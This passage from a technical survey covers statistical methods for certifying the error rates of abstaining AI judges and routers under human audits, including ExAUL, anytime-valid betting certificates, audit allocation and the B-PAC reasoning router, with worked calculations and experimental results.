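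When the stream switched from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, the risk rose sharply under Exp3-IX but stayed under control with ExAUL. In mixed streams of 60,000 items with a target of 10%, GPT-5.4's selective risk under ExAUL was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions and 13.8% when four fifths did. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to the harder questions, not a failure of the learner. The theorem allows an excess this large, but an operator would still have missed the target after 60,000 items.

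Much of the difficulty comes from ties in the confidence score. On Natural Questions, 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers shared the highest score, and 14.8% of those were wrong. No threshold can separate tied answers, so ExAUL moves towards abstaining on everything if the target α is below 14.8%. The excess number of errors then stays small, but the selective risk can remain above α because it is an average over the few answers ExAUL accepted while still learning.

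In the dialogue test, GPT-5.4-mini asked questions about a passage and changed the subject after at most ten turns, GPT-5.4 answered, and another copy of GPT-5.4-mini marked the answers. After 15,000 questions, ExAUL's selective risk was about 11%, just above the 10% target, compared with about 19% without abstention.

In another test, GPT-5.4-mini received the record of past decisions and chose questions to try to make ExAUL fail. It first picked only hard questions, which led ExAUL to abstain more. It then mixed in easy questions on which the answering model had low confidence, but the selective risk stayed below the 20% target. This adversary had access to neither the algorithm nor the confidence scores, so it was much weaker than the one in the theorem.

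### Shortlists and random queries

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) considers a model that answers with a set of labels and learns the true label only if the set contains it. A judge would be in this position if it gave a teacher a shortlist of grades, and the teacher either picked the right one or rejected the list. When the set contains the label, the algorithm can work out whether the set at every other threshold would have contained it too. When it doesn't, the algorithm can infer only that every smaller set would also have missed the label. With two possible verdicts, rejecting one reveals the other, so no labels are missing.

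Yang and colleagues also derive their guarantee from a regret bound, but low regret on their loss pushes the miss rate towards zero rather than α. With α = 10%, the loss is 0.19 if the set contains the label and 0.91 if it does not, plus a term for the set's size that vanishes as the horizon grows. Listing every label is therefore close to optimal in the long run. In a test on aerofoil noise with a 10% target, the algorithm's miss rate stayed below the target and its sets were larger than those of the alternatives. On 50,000 ImageNet pictures, its miss rate approached the 15% target even when the scoring function changed over time.

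A model may also get no feedback on its predictions. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) handle this case in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* with an algorithm called OCPQ. For each item, OCPQ queries the true label with a fixed probability, regardless of the model's confidence. Otherwise it issues a prediction set and gets no feedback on it. Each queried label shows how every threshold would have performed on that item, and inverse probability weighting turns these results into unbiased estimates.

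Skalse and colleagues set the query probability to T^(−1/3) for a stream of T items, so 30,000 items need about 970 queries. With K thresholds, the expected share of sets that contain the label falls short of the chosen level by at most (2√(ln K) + 1)/T^(1/3), or 14 percentage points for this stream with 20 thresholds. This gap shrinks more slowly than ExAUL's, but the regret from which it is derived grows at the best possible rate for this kind of feedback. The theorem assumes that the adversary fixes the whole stream in advance. It also counts a set of all labels, which for a judge means escalation, as a success, so the guarantee does not limit the selective risk of a judge's accepted verdicts.

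One experiment used a classifier that sorted prompts into a safe class and 13 kinds of risk. Its accuracy was 78.5% on ordinary prompts and 59.1% on prompts rewritten to evade it. OCPQ queried about 5% of the labels and reached the same coverage as adaptive conformal inference, which used every label, with only somewhat larger prediction sets.

### When users misreport errors

ExAUL's guarantee covers only the errors that users report. It holds in adversarial streams, where someone may choose difficult items and change tactics, but it doesn't account for users who lie about errors. Suppose users of the three-band judge report one error in ten and the operator treats silence as approval. The low band then appears to have an error rate of 3.5%, and ExAUL learns to accept everything. The reported selective risk is 1%, while the true risk is 10.2%. If users instead reported every error but also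 complained about 5% of correct verdicts, the high band's apparent error rate would be 6.9%, and ExAUL would learn to abstain on everything.

Appeals are likely to be biased in two ways. A student whose mark is too low has a reason to dispute it, while one whose mark is too high does not. Some students will also dispute correct marks if they lose nothing by appealing. The operator can check complaints before counting them as errors, but this won't reveal the errors that nobody reports.

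Lee and colleagues tested random misreporting on Natural Questions with the 20% target. For Llama, relabelling 20% of wrong answers as correct raised ExAUL's true selective risk from 19.9% to 22.3%. For GPT-5.4, the opposite noise, relabelling 20% of correct answers as wrong, did more harm and raised the risk from 18.1% to 22.4%. The tied scores probably explain this. The noise raises the apparent error rate of the top-scoring answers from 14.8% to about 32%, which pushes ExAUL towards abstaining on everything, so its early mistakes dominate the average.

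Strategic users can choose which verdicts to misreport. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) allows any sequence of reports to be flipped and shows that this can severely degrade the long-run guarantee of adaptive conformal methods. For a judge that updates only on accepted verdicts, hiding errors amounting to 3% of those verdicts can add three percentage points to the true error rate, however long the system runs. The paper proposes filtering out suspect feedback using the structure of the threshold's movements, and actively compensating for the flips. Both methods improved calibration in experiments.

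Missing feedback is probably the more common problem. Woisetschläger, Mammadli and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Optimal LLM Routing with Limited User Feedback under User Satisfaction Guarantees*, note that users may react to fewer than 5% of requests. Their system chooses a language model for each request to minimize cost while keeping enough users satisfied. When a user gives no feedback, the system uses a predictor's estimate of whether the user was satisfied, so the satisfaction guarantee depends on the predictor's accuracy. The training method gives unbiased updates if the chance of feedback is the same for all requests and models. This condition fails if dissatisfied users respond more often.

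Inverse probability weighting can't correct for silence either, because the operator doesn't know how likely each user was to react, whereas in a random audit the sampling probabilities are known.

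## Anytime-valid thresholds from randomly queried labels

If the operator chooses cases to audit at random and logs each case's probability of being chosen, a threshold can have a guarantee that holds at every moment. In *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024) construct such a threshold for models that answer with a set of possible labels. Earlier methods calibrated these sets once, so that their average loss stays below a limit with high probability. In the new method, labels arrive one at a time, and the system chooses at random which ones to request.

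An abstaining judge fits the same mathematics if an accepted error has a loss of 1 and everything else, including an escalation, has a loss of 0. The average loss is then the marginal risk (*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) changes the test to cover selective risk). The guarantee is

P(the threshold in use has a risk of at most α at every moment) ≥ 1 − δ.

### Betting against an unsafe threshold

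Take one candidate threshold and suppose for now that people label every item. The null hypothesis is that the threshold is unsafe, with a risk of at least α. A gambler starts with one unit of wealth and bets against this hypothesis on each item. After t items with losses ℓ₁, ..., ℓₜ, the wealth is

Wₜ = (1 + λ₁(α − ℓ₁)) × (1 + λ₂(α − ℓ₂)) × ... × (1 + λₜ(α − ℓₜ)).

The number λ is the size of the bet. With α = 5% and λ = 0.6, a correct verdict multiplies the wealth by 1.03 and an error multiplies it by 0.43. The formula for wealth as a product of these factors comes from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020). *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* also proves that every fair betting game against a given mean has this form, so the operator chooses only how much to bet.

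This wealth is an e-process when each bet λ is predictable and at most 1/(1 − α). Predictable means that the operator fixes λ before seeing the item. An operator who chose λ after seeing the label could bet only on correct verdicts, and the wealth would grow whatever the error rate. If the threshold's true risk is R, the expected value of the next factor is 1 + λ(α − R). Under the null hypothesis R is at least α, so this value is at most 1 and the expected wealth cannot rise at any step. The expected wealth is therefore at most 1 at any stopping time. The upper limit on λ keeps the wealth nonnegative.

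Ville's inequality follows from a particular stopping rule. Suppose the gambler stops when the wealth first reaches 1/δ, or after n items if that comes sooner. The expected wealth on stopping is at most 1. It is also at least 1/δ times the probability that the wealth reached 1/δ, so this probability is at most δ. The same bound holds for every n, and hence for an unlimited stream. With δ = 5%, the operator can certify the threshold as soon as its wealth reaches 20.

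### From one threshold to all of them

The operator runs one such bet for each candidate threshold on the same labels. A thousand bets would normally need a correction for multiple testing, because each has its own chance of passing an unsafe threshold. But loosening the threshold can only add accepted errors, so it never lowers the marginal risk. A single point therefore separates the strict, safe candidates from the loose, unsafe ones.

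As in the one-time certificate of Jung and colleagues, the operator starts at the strictest candidate threshold and moves down, but a candidate now passes if its wealth has ever reached 1/δ. As before, the operator can arrive at an unsafe threshold only if the strictest unsafe one falsely passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

If the bet sizes are the same for all candidate thresholds, a looser threshold never has more wealth than a stricter one, because it loses on every item on which the stricter one loses. The operator can then use the loosest threshold whose wealth has ever reached 1/δ.

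This operator, unlike one who reruns the one-time certificate, can start tonight's sequence at the threshold that passed yesterday, because the failure probability δ covers all nights together.

### Labels drawn at random

Now suppose the operator requests the label of item x with probability q(x). Let L be 1 if the label is requested and 0 otherwise. Inverse probability weighting changes each factor to

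1 + λ(α − Lℓ/q(x)).

Since L equals 1 with probability q(x), the weighted loss has the same expected value as the loss. The proof above still holds, except that a single weighted loss can now be as large as 1/q(x). To keep the wealth nonnegative, the operator must cap the bet at 1/(1/q_min − α), where q_min is the smallest query probability. With α = 5%, the cap is 1.05 when people label everything and 0.05 when q_min is 5%.

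Escalation plus audits is a labelling policy of this kind. People label every item below the current threshold (q = 1) and audit a random sample of those above it (q = 5%, say). The policy may change whenever the threshold does, because the threshold depends only on past data.

A label can matter for one candidate threshold and not for another. If the three-band judge currently accepts only the high band, labels from the middle band provide no evidence about the current threshold, because those items have zero loss under it. They count towards the bet on a looser threshold that would accept those items. With λ = 0.03, an error on an escalated middle-band item reduces the looser candidate's wealth by about 3%, whereas an error found by a 5% audit in the high band reduces it by about 60%. The small cap applies to both because the operator fixes the bet before knowing which band the item will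 come from.

An accepted verdict that nobody audits multiplies the wealth by 1.0015 in this example, whether or not it is correct. The occasional audited error offsets these increases because it counts 20 times.

If q = 0 for accepted verdicts, no observed losses offset the growth in wealth. An operator who still counted unseen losses as zero would see the wealth multiply by 1.0015 with every high-band item and reach 20 after about 2,000 items, or a little over three days, even if every verdict were wrong. Skipping the unlabelled items instead would leave the wealth at 1 forever. No other formula can help, because labels from escalated items alone are the same whether the high band's error rate is 2% or 8%.

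### How long the high band takes

Suppose the operator wants to certify that the high band's error rate is at most 5%, with δ = 5%, and the true rate is 2%. The test uses high-band items only, so marginal and selective risk coincide. Wealth multiplies, so its long-run growth depends on the expected logarithm of each factor. The best constant bet is

λ = (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.63.

A correct verdict then multiplies the wealth by 0.98/0.95, or 1.032, and an error multiplies it by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. The expected growth per label is

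0.98 × ln 1.0316 + 0.02 × ln 0.4 = 0.0305 − 0.0183 = 0.0121.

The wealth must reach 20, and ln 20 is 3.00. Dividing by the unrounded growth, 0.01214, gives about 247 labels.

This is an average, and individual runs vary widely. If the first 97 labels reveal no errors, which happens in about one run in seven, the wealth reaches 20 at that point. Each error delays certification by about 30 labels. The standard deviation is about 170 labels, so a run that needs 400 is not unusual.

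No other method could need fewer samples on average. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that if a sequential test has a false-pass probability of at most δ and eventually certifies a safe threshold, it needs an average of at least ln(1/δ)/D independent samples. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the kl in KL-PBD's confidence bound) between the true distribution and the nearest unsafe one. When the true error rate is 2% and the nearest unsafe rate is 5%, D is 0.01214, the growth rate found above.

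The operator doesn't know in advance that the error rate is 2%, so a real run will usually take longer. A bet tuned to an error rate of 3% would need about 294 labels, and one tuned to 1% would need about 364. A bet at the cap would lose everything at the first error. In practice the operator estimates the bet from past labels, and an online learning algorithm can bring the average growth close to that of the best constant bet. Agrawal and colleagues also show that as the true rate approaches the limit, the number of labels needed generally grows faster than one over the divergence, by an extra factor that grows extremely slowly.

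Checking the results at any time requires fairly few extra labels here. If the labels contain four errors, a one-time binomial test with δ = 5% passes at 181 labels, provided the operator fixed that number in advance. The e-process with the best bet passes at 219.

With 5% audits, an audited error occurs on one item in 1,000 on average. The best bet shrinks to 0.030, an audited error again multiplies the wealth by 0.4, and every other item multiplies it by 1.0015. The expected growth per item is

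0.999 × ln 1.0015 + 0.001 × ln 0.4 = 0.00150 − 0.00092 = 0.00058.

Without rounding, this gives about 5,120 items, of which people audit 256. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates. The last column assumes 600 high-band items a day.

| True error rate | Labels if people label everything | Items at a 5% audit rate | Audits | Days with audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 121 | 2,500 | 125 | 4 |
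| 2% | 247 | 5,120 | 256 | 9 |
| 3% | 613 | 12,790 | 639 | 21 |
| 4% | 2,659 | 55,640 | 2,782 | 93 |

Auditing therefore hardly changes how many labels the certificate needs, but mainly changes how long they take to arrive. At a 1% audit rate, the 2% band would need 257 audits over six weeks, and at 20% it would need 255 over two days. The small surplus over 247 comes from chance variation in the number of audits. An operator with a single constant audit rate could avoid this surplus by betting only on audited items. Weighting is necessary when the query probability differs between items, as it does when the test covers both escalated and accepted items.

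For certification, the risk's distance from the limit matters far more than the audit rate. Accepting the high and middle bands gives a marginal risk of 4.95%, just within a 5% limit. To certify it, the operator would need more than a million items, or more than three years of traffic, even with a human label on every item.

An operator can avoid the nine-day wait with a new judge by starting the threshold so high that people label everything. The operator then collects 247 high-band labels in less than half a day and can certify the band without audits. Audits are needed afterwards, because the high band's errors also count towards the risk of every looser threshold.

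### Predicted risk and the best audit policy

Labels go further when the operator can predict where the errors are. Let r̂(x) be a predicted loss for item x, taken for example from a second model. Xu and colleagues replace the weighted loss with

r̂(x) + (L/q(x)) × (ℓ − r̂(x)).

The prediction estimates the loss on every item, and the queried labels correct its mistakes. The expected value is still the true loss, because L/q(x) averages 1 and the predictions cancel. The guarantee therefore holds for any predictor fixed before the label arrives, though a bad one slows certification. The variance is smallest when r̂(x) is the true probability of an accepted error.

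For a given labelling budget B, meaning the share of items that people can label, the best policy in their analysis is

q(x) = B × σ(x)/(average of σ),

where σ(x) is the standard deviation of the loss given the item's features. The reason is that an item contributes σ²/q to the variance and q to the cost. At the optimum, one more unit of labelling effort must reduce the variance equally everywhere, which requires σ²/q² to be constant.

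For an accepted verdict with error probability p, σ is √(p(1 − p)). A verdict with a 15% chance of error should therefore get about two and a half times as many audits as one with a 2% chance, although it is seven and a half times as likely to be wrong. The earlier PinSieve example audited 10% of items near the threshold and 1% of those far from it. That tenfold difference is optimal only if the error rates differ by a factor of about 100.

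How much this saves depends on the predictor. Suppose a second model flags a tenth of the verdicts in the high band, and 15.5% of the flagged verdicts are wrong, compared with only 0.5% of the rest. With the same 30 audits a day, the best policy audits 18% of the flagged verdicts and 3.5% of the rest. This halves the variance of the estimated loss compared with auditing uniformly without predictions, but certification still takes about 4,260 items, only a sixth fewer than before.

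The two figures differ because the formula optimises a simplified lower bound on the growth of wealth, in which only the variance limits growth. An error among the unflagged verdicts now counts 28 times instead of 20, and the operator has to keep the bet small enough not to lose all the wealth on one such error. The variance is a better guide when the true risk is close to the limit, because the best bets are then small.

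In practice the operator must learn the predictor, the query probabilities and the bets during the run. Xu and colleagues bound the growth lost to this learning in terms of the regret of the bets, the error in the query probabilities and the squared error of the predictions. Their analysis requires every query probability to stay above a fixed positive minimum.

### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues tested four labelling policies with a risk limit of 10% and δ = 5%. One labelled every item and another labelled 30% at random. The other two also had a 30% budget but queried more often where the loss was uncertain. One used a pretrained model's estimates, and the other kept refining them as labels arrived.

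In the simulation, a classifier gave each item a probability of being positive, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and these probabilities were exactly right. The loss was 1 if the classifier flagged a negative item. Over 100 runs of 2,500 labels each, the two targeted policies came closer to the ideal threshold of about 0.55 than the other two at every number of labels. Under each of the four policies, fewer than 5% of runs ever used an unsafe threshold.

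The second experiment used sets of possible classes for ImageNet photographs, with a loss of 1 if a set omitted the right class. With up to 3,000 labels per run, the two targeted policies again had the best thresholds, and the safety limit held. The two policies performed almost identically, so refining the pretrained estimates added little.

The variance formula gives a rough estimate of the possible label savings. At the ideal threshold in the simulation, each estimated loss has a variance of 0.32 under random querying and 0.12 under the best policy with perfect predictions. Near the limit, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to the variance, so the best policy should need little more than a third as many labels as random querying.

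An abstaining judge would probably save less. In the simulation, more than half of the items score below the threshold, and their loss is zero whatever their label. Not querying them would reduce the variance from 0.32 to 0.14, which is most of the total improvement. For a judge, the corresponding items are the escalated ones, which people have to label anyway. The operator can save only on audits, where the benefit depends on how well the operator can predict which confident verdicts are wrong.

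### A fixed safety margin instead of bets

Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, give the same guarantee without bets. After n labels, the operator chooses the loosest threshold whose observed risk is at most α − γₙ. For losses between 0 and 1 and α up to 50%, the margin is

γₙ = 1.44 × √(α(1 − α)hₙ/n), with hₙ = 2 ln(log₂(n/m) + 1) + ln(π²/(6δ)).

The operator fixes the starting size m in advance, and the formula applies once n reaches m. The first term of hₙ accounts for the repeated looks and grows so slowly that the margin still shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. Hultberg and colleagues prove that if a margin fixed in advance shrinks any faster than this, the threshold will at some point be unsafe with probability one.

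The formula is easier to audit than a thousand wealth processes and shows how quickly the risk approaches α, but it needs more labels. With α = δ = 5%, no threshold can pass before 138 labels, even if the judge makes no errors. If the high band's observed error rate is 2%, it passes after about 640 labels with the default starting size m, or after about 380 if the operator happened to set m to 380. With the best bet, a wealth process needs 247. The method also assumes that every calibration item is labeled, so it has no equivalent of the audit policy.

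In a simulation with a 5% limit and δ = 10%, Hultberg and colleagues compared their anytime-valid margin with one that is valid only at a fixed sample size. Many runs with the fixed-size margin exceeded the limit at some point as labels accumulated, while most runs with the anytime-valid margin stayed below it throughout. On ImageNet, the anytime-valid method needed only slightly more labels to produce sets of the same size.

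They also cover a shift between calibration and deployment. The operator must know each item's importance weight, the ratio of its frequency in deployment to its frequency in calibration. Suppose the three-band judge moves to traffic with 30% high, 45% middle and 25% low confidence. The weights are then 0.5, 1.8 and 1.67. Accepting the high and middle bands has a marginal risk of 7.35% on the new traffic, and the weighted calibration labels estimate that figure correctly as long as the error rate within each band is unchanged. If the high band's error rate has risen from 2% to 8%, weights based on confidence do not correct for the change.

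At α = 5%, this protection requires roughly twenty times as many labels for a given margin, because the weighted version replaces the variance α(1 − α) in the margin with the average squared weight, which is at least about 1. Even if no shift has occurred and all weights equal 1, the high band would need at least 8,000 labels. Hultberg and colleagues leave the problem of incorrect weights open.

### A certificate that does not expire

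The guarantee of Xu and colleagues requires the logged query probabilities to be correct. If the operator assigns 5% of accepted verdicts to auditors, but they complete only 60% of those, the real query probability is 3%. The weighted losses are then on average only 60% as large as they should be, and the test can certify error rates of up to 8.3% as if they were 5%. The bias is worse if auditors skip the hard cases, because those contain more errors.

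The other main condition is that the items come from one stable distribution. For a single threshold, the betting argument only needs the mean to stay the same. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that it then holds even if an adversary chooses each new distribution after seeing the past data and the next bet. If the mean changes, a certificate only rejects the hypothesis that the risk was at or above α the whole time. For example, if the high band's error rate is 1% on weekdays and 12% at weekends, it averages 4.1%, and a small constant bet will eventually certify the band even though the judge exceeds its limit every weekend.

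*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) describes both the risk of a threshold and the set of safe thresholds as functions of time. A certificate based on the highest wealth ever reached does not account for changes over time, so once the high band has passed, it remains certified even if its error rate rises to 8% on day 50.

Watching the current wealth for a decline would not solve the problem. With 5% audits from the first day, the wealth would have grown to about 40 million by day 50. It would then shrink by a factor of almost four a day, taking about 11 days to fall below 20, while the judge made 48 errors a day in the high band instead of 12. A better past record would make this delay longer. Ville's inequality also gives no probability for how soon such a decline must appear, so a drift alarm needs a separate test.

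*Drift-to-Action Controllers* keeps its certificate current by bounding the risk only within a recent window of items. The system draws a uniform random sample from the window, requests labels for it and computes an upper bound on the risk from those labels. When there are signs of drift, it samples more items, as far as the labelling budget allows. Uniform sampling makes the bound valid with few assumptions about how the stream changed. But labels from earlier windows aren't reused, so at 30 audits a day, a new certificate for the high band takes about nine days. It describes the average risk over those days and can miss a deterioration that began on the last of them.

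## A routing threshold that decides which labels are seen

Xu and colleagues allow any labelling policy whose probabilities the operator knows. In an abstaining judge, the threshold largely determines this policy, because people label whatever the judge escalates. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents B-PAC, a routing system that uses such a threshold to send easy questions to a fast language model and hard ones to a slow model that reasons at length before answering. B-PAC can measure the fast model's loss only when both models run, because it compares the fast model's answer with the slow model's.

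The fast model corresponds to the judge and the slow model to the human reviewer. Running the slow model on a hard question is an escalation, and running it on an easy one is an audit. B-PAC scores uncertainty instead of confidence, so a higher threshold accepts more answers.

### One round of B-PAC

Suppose α = 8%, δ = 10% and the current threshold is 0.20. The fast model answers a question, and B-PAC computes an uncertainty score, such as one minus the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. If the score is 0.20 or more, the slow model always runs. This question scores 0.12, so the slow model runs only with a small exploration probability ρ, here 5%. The user gets the slow model's answer if it runs and the fast model's answer otherwise.

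B-PAC then updates the evidence for every candidate threshold u. As in the betting test of Xu and colleagues, each candidate has a wealth that starts at 1, and each round multiplies it by 1 + λ(α − Z), where

Z = (1 − ρ) × ℓ/π if the slow model ran and the score is below u, and Z = 0 otherwise.

Here ℓ is the fast model's loss, π is the probability that the slow model ran, and λ is a bet fixed before the round. The factor 1 − ρ appears because exploration replaces a share ρ of the fast model's errors before users see them.

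In most rounds the slow model doesn't run, and with λ = 0.04 every candidate's wealth grows by 0.32%. If it does run and the fast model was wrong, the error counts as 0.95/0.05 = 19 errors, and every candidate above 0.12 loses 76% of its wealth. Candidates at or below 0.12 would have escalated this question, so their wealth still grows by 0.32%.

Finally, B-PAC moves the threshold to the highest candidate for which it and all lower candidates have a wealth of at least 1/δ = 10. If the candidates between 0.12 and 0.20 had a wealth of 30, they now have 7.3, and the threshold falls to 0.12. At the same bet, they need about 100 questions without an observed error to pass again. Meanwhile, the slow model answers every question that scores between 0.12 and 0.20. A further error there therefore counts as 0.95 errors instead of 19, which makes the evidence about these scores more precise.

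Xu and colleagues' certificate never expires because it uses the highest wealth a candidate has reached. B-PAC uses the current wealth, so it can withdraw a threshold it has already accepted.

### What exploration costs

Without exploration, accepted answers would produce no evidence, and by the two-world argument no rule could detect a rise in their error rate. The operator also has to weight the labels that exploration produces. O-naive, one of the baselines, uses no weights and counts every unobserved loss as zero, so with 5% exploration it counts only about one in 20 of the fast model's errors on accepted questions.

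Kilbertus and colleagues, who recommended randomised decisions for lenders, also showed that a lender can learn the best policy from the data these decisions produce. They update the policy by gradient steps, and their result is about the quality of the lender's eventual decisions. B-PAC also limits the risk during learning.

A lower exploration probability reduces calls to the slow model but requires smaller bets, because each explored error then counts for more. The table applies B-PAC's betting rule with α = 8% and δ = 10%. The first row uses the warm-up that Yu and colleagues recommend, and the other rows hold the exploration probability constant.

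| Exploration probability | Error-free questions before any threshold can pass | Audits per 1,000 accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (warm-up) | about 50 | 700 |
| 20% | about 130 | 200 |
| 5% | about 610 | 50 |
| 1% | about 3,170 | 10 |

B-PAC therefore explores with probability 70% during a warm-up of 200 questions and 5% afterwards. On two benchmarks, this schedule was more efficient than constant probabilities of 5%, 20%, 30% or 70%. A warm-up of 10 questions was too short and a very long one wasted slow-model calls, but results varied little between these extremes.

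Part of the slow start at 5% exploration is avoidable. The threshold begins at zero, so the slow model answers every question and B-PAC observes every loss. The safety theorem would allow much larger bets during this phase. With those bets, the first threshold could pass after about 37 error-free questions, even at 5%. The bets need to shrink only once the fast model's answers start being returned unchecked.

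### What the theorems cover

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold in use has a risk of at most α at every moment. It assumes that questions arrive independently from one fixed distribution, that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and that B-PAC fixes each bet before the outcome is known. A poor uncertainty score does not affect safety, but it means the system will save little.

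The risk here is marginal and measured against the slow model's answers. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that B-PAC's offline predecessor can meet its limit overall while some groups of questions have much larger losses. The same is true of B-PAC. Yu and colleagues suggest separate betting games for different kinds of traffic, mainly to make the system easier to scale. This would also give each group its own certificate, but each game would have its own δ, and evidence would accumulate more slowly in each.

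The efficiency theorem is weaker than its name suggests. For any one candidate threshold, it compares B-PAC's bets with the best constant bet in hindsight, using a quadratic approximation to the logarithm of wealth. After T questions, the shortfall is at most proportional to log T. With 5% exploration and 4,000 questions, the bound on the shortfall is about 1,560, but the best constant bet can gain at most about 15. The bound becomes informative only after roughly 550,000 questions, and it does not directly limit the number of slow-model calls.

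Yu and colleagues also claim anytime-valid control for non-stationary data, whose distribution changes over time. Their theorem for this case holds for any stream but requires a stricter rule. The operator divides δ among the candidate thresholds in advance, and the wealth required for each candidate rises accordingly. With 1,001 candidates and equal shares, the required wealth rises from 10 to 10,010, which takes about four times as long to reach at a constant growth rate.

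Even then, the theorem covers only an average of the risk that the current threshold would have had in each past round, weighted by the size of the bets. Suppose the three-band judge accepts the high band under a 5% limit, and the band's error rate jumps from 2% to 30% after 50 days. With equal bets, the average stays below 5% for almost 16 more days, although the current marginal risk is 17%. The theorem's guarantee would still hold if the judge kept accepting the band throughout those days.

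The experiments on changing data use the original, looser rule, which Yu and colleagues recommend for practical use because it stayed within the limit in their tests. Neither safety theorem covers this rule on changing data, so the evidence for using it there is only empirical.

### Savings and realised loss

The fast and slow models were two versions of Qwen3-4B. Yu and colleagues tested them on competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro), difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) and open-ended instructions (Magpie). Another language model scored the Magpie answers. In the main tests, α was 8% and δ was 10%.

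The largest saving came on Magpie with 100 BIG-Bench Hard questions mixed in, where the slow model ran on 18.99% of questions and the average loss stayed below 8%. The system still used 58.63% as many tokens as the slow model alone would have, because the fast model answers every question first. On MMLU-Pro, the slow model ran on 47.04% of questions.

The next table compares B-PAC with two ways of shortening the slow model's reasoning. Chain of Draft prompts the model to reason in very brief notes, and NoThinking skips the reasoning. Token use is relative to the slow model's.

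| Method | MATH: loss | MATH: tokens | MMLU-Pro: loss | MMLU-Pro: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PAC | 3% | 68% | 3% | 77% |
| Chain of Draft | 12% | 96% | 10% | 74% |
| NoThinking | 16% | 77% | 12% | 77% |

B-PAC was the only one of the three to stay within the limit, but it used less than half of the permitted loss. O-naive exceeded the limit. Another baseline used the same weighted losses as B-PAC but replaced the bets with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that doesn't depend on how rare errors are, and it sent nearly everything to the slow model. With 5% exploration, its safety margin after 4,000 questions is still about 94 percentage points, which is too large for any useful threshold to pass.

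B-PAC's predecessor, offline PAC reasoning, sets one threshold from a calibration set and keeps it. When Yu and colleagues calibrated it on hard questions and then switched to easy ones, it saved almost nothing. When the questions became harder over time, it exceeded a 5% limit, while B-PAC tightened its threshold and stayed within the limit. Both tests break the assumption the offline method depends on. On a stable stream of MATH questions, the offline method saved slightly more than B-PAC, because B-PAC keeps exploring.

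### When the reference is a person

In slides on *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning*, Yu (2026) suggests that B-PAC could send high-risk requests to human operators. The same calculations apply, and the savings could be larger. A judge costs far less than a reviewer, so avoiding 81% of reviews would save nearly 81% of the cost, compared with the 41% of tokens saved on Magpie. But exploration also becomes expensive. For the three-band judge, reducing audits from 5% to 1% of the high band would save 24 reviews a day but make certification about five times slower.

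People are also slower than B-PAC's slow model, which answers before the round ends. A human label that takes a day arrives after the judge has routed 1,000 more items. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that such delays can make a threshold controller overshoot, but they don't necessarily invalidate a certificate. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* keeps its risk bound valid as long as the choice of items to label doesn't depend on labels still to come, though the bound is looser until those labels arrive. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), confidence sequences contained the true values throughout in at least 95% of trials with late audits, against a target of 90%, but each pattern of delay had only 20 trials. When a few audits took very long, the procedure needed at most 12 extra rounds in 95% of trials.

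A B-PAC operator must not count a pending label as a loss of zero. The simplest safe procedure is to update the wealth in the order items arrived and pause at the first missing label. If the operator instead used labels as they came in, and reviewers finished easy cases first, the early evidence would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

Human inconsistency is harder to handle. The safety proof still holds if the loss contains random noise that averages to zero, but mistaken labels on yes-or-no verdicts don't average out. When the judge is usually right, reviewers who make independent mistakes mostly mark correct verdicts as errors, which makes the threshold too strict. If reviewers see the judge's verdict and tend to go along with it, they miss real errors, and the threshold becomes too loose.

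The experiments exclude this problem by design. On the three benchmarks with checkable answers, Yu and colleagues kept only questions that the slow model had answered correctly, which removed 25% of the MMLU-Pro sample. On the full sample, an 8% limit relative to the slow model would guarantee only an error rate of at most about 33%.

### Certifying a fixed dataset

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) solves an easier problem, in which all the items are available before anyone sets a threshold. An AI model labels a fixed dataset and gives each label an uncertainty score. The algorithm draws a random batch of items for experts to label. For each candidate threshold, it computes an upper bound on the share of the whole dataset that would be wrong if the AI's labels with scores below the threshold were kept. It chooses the lowest threshold whose bound exceeds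 α, and experts label every item with a score at or above it.

With probability at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction α of the finished labels are wrong. This probability is only over the algorithm's own random draws, and every item could have entered the batch, so the items can depend on each other or come from a changing source.

Candès and colleagues used GPT-4o to label texts, with α = δ = 5%. The method saved 14% of expert labels on the political bias of news articles, 18% on misinformation and 28% on headlines about global warming. GPT-4o's labels alone were wrong on 19 to 38% of items. With an image model, the method saved 60% on ImageNet. For the news articles, a trained router that chose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the saving to 42%.

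*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds to divide items among a fast model, a reasoning model and a person. It estimates the error for each pair of thresholds from a calibration set and chooses the cheapest pair whose upper bound on error is within the limit α. On 500 competition mathematics problems with a 5% limit, HyPAC saved 78.5% of the cost of human labelling at an average error of 4.0%. PAC labelling with only the fast model saved 70.9%. These savings depend on the paper's assumption that a human label costs as much as 32,768 generated tokens.

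HyPAC's proof has a gap because it uses the argument for testing thresholds in a fixed order, which works when there is a single strictest unsafe threshold. With two thresholds, many pairs lie just beyond the safe region, and each has its own chance of passing the test by luck. Testing pairs along one path chosen in advance would repair the proof. The main experiments also use a bound that is valid only for large samples, and in one test the 95th percentile of the loss occasionally exceeded the limit.

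### Why a batch certificate does not cover a stream

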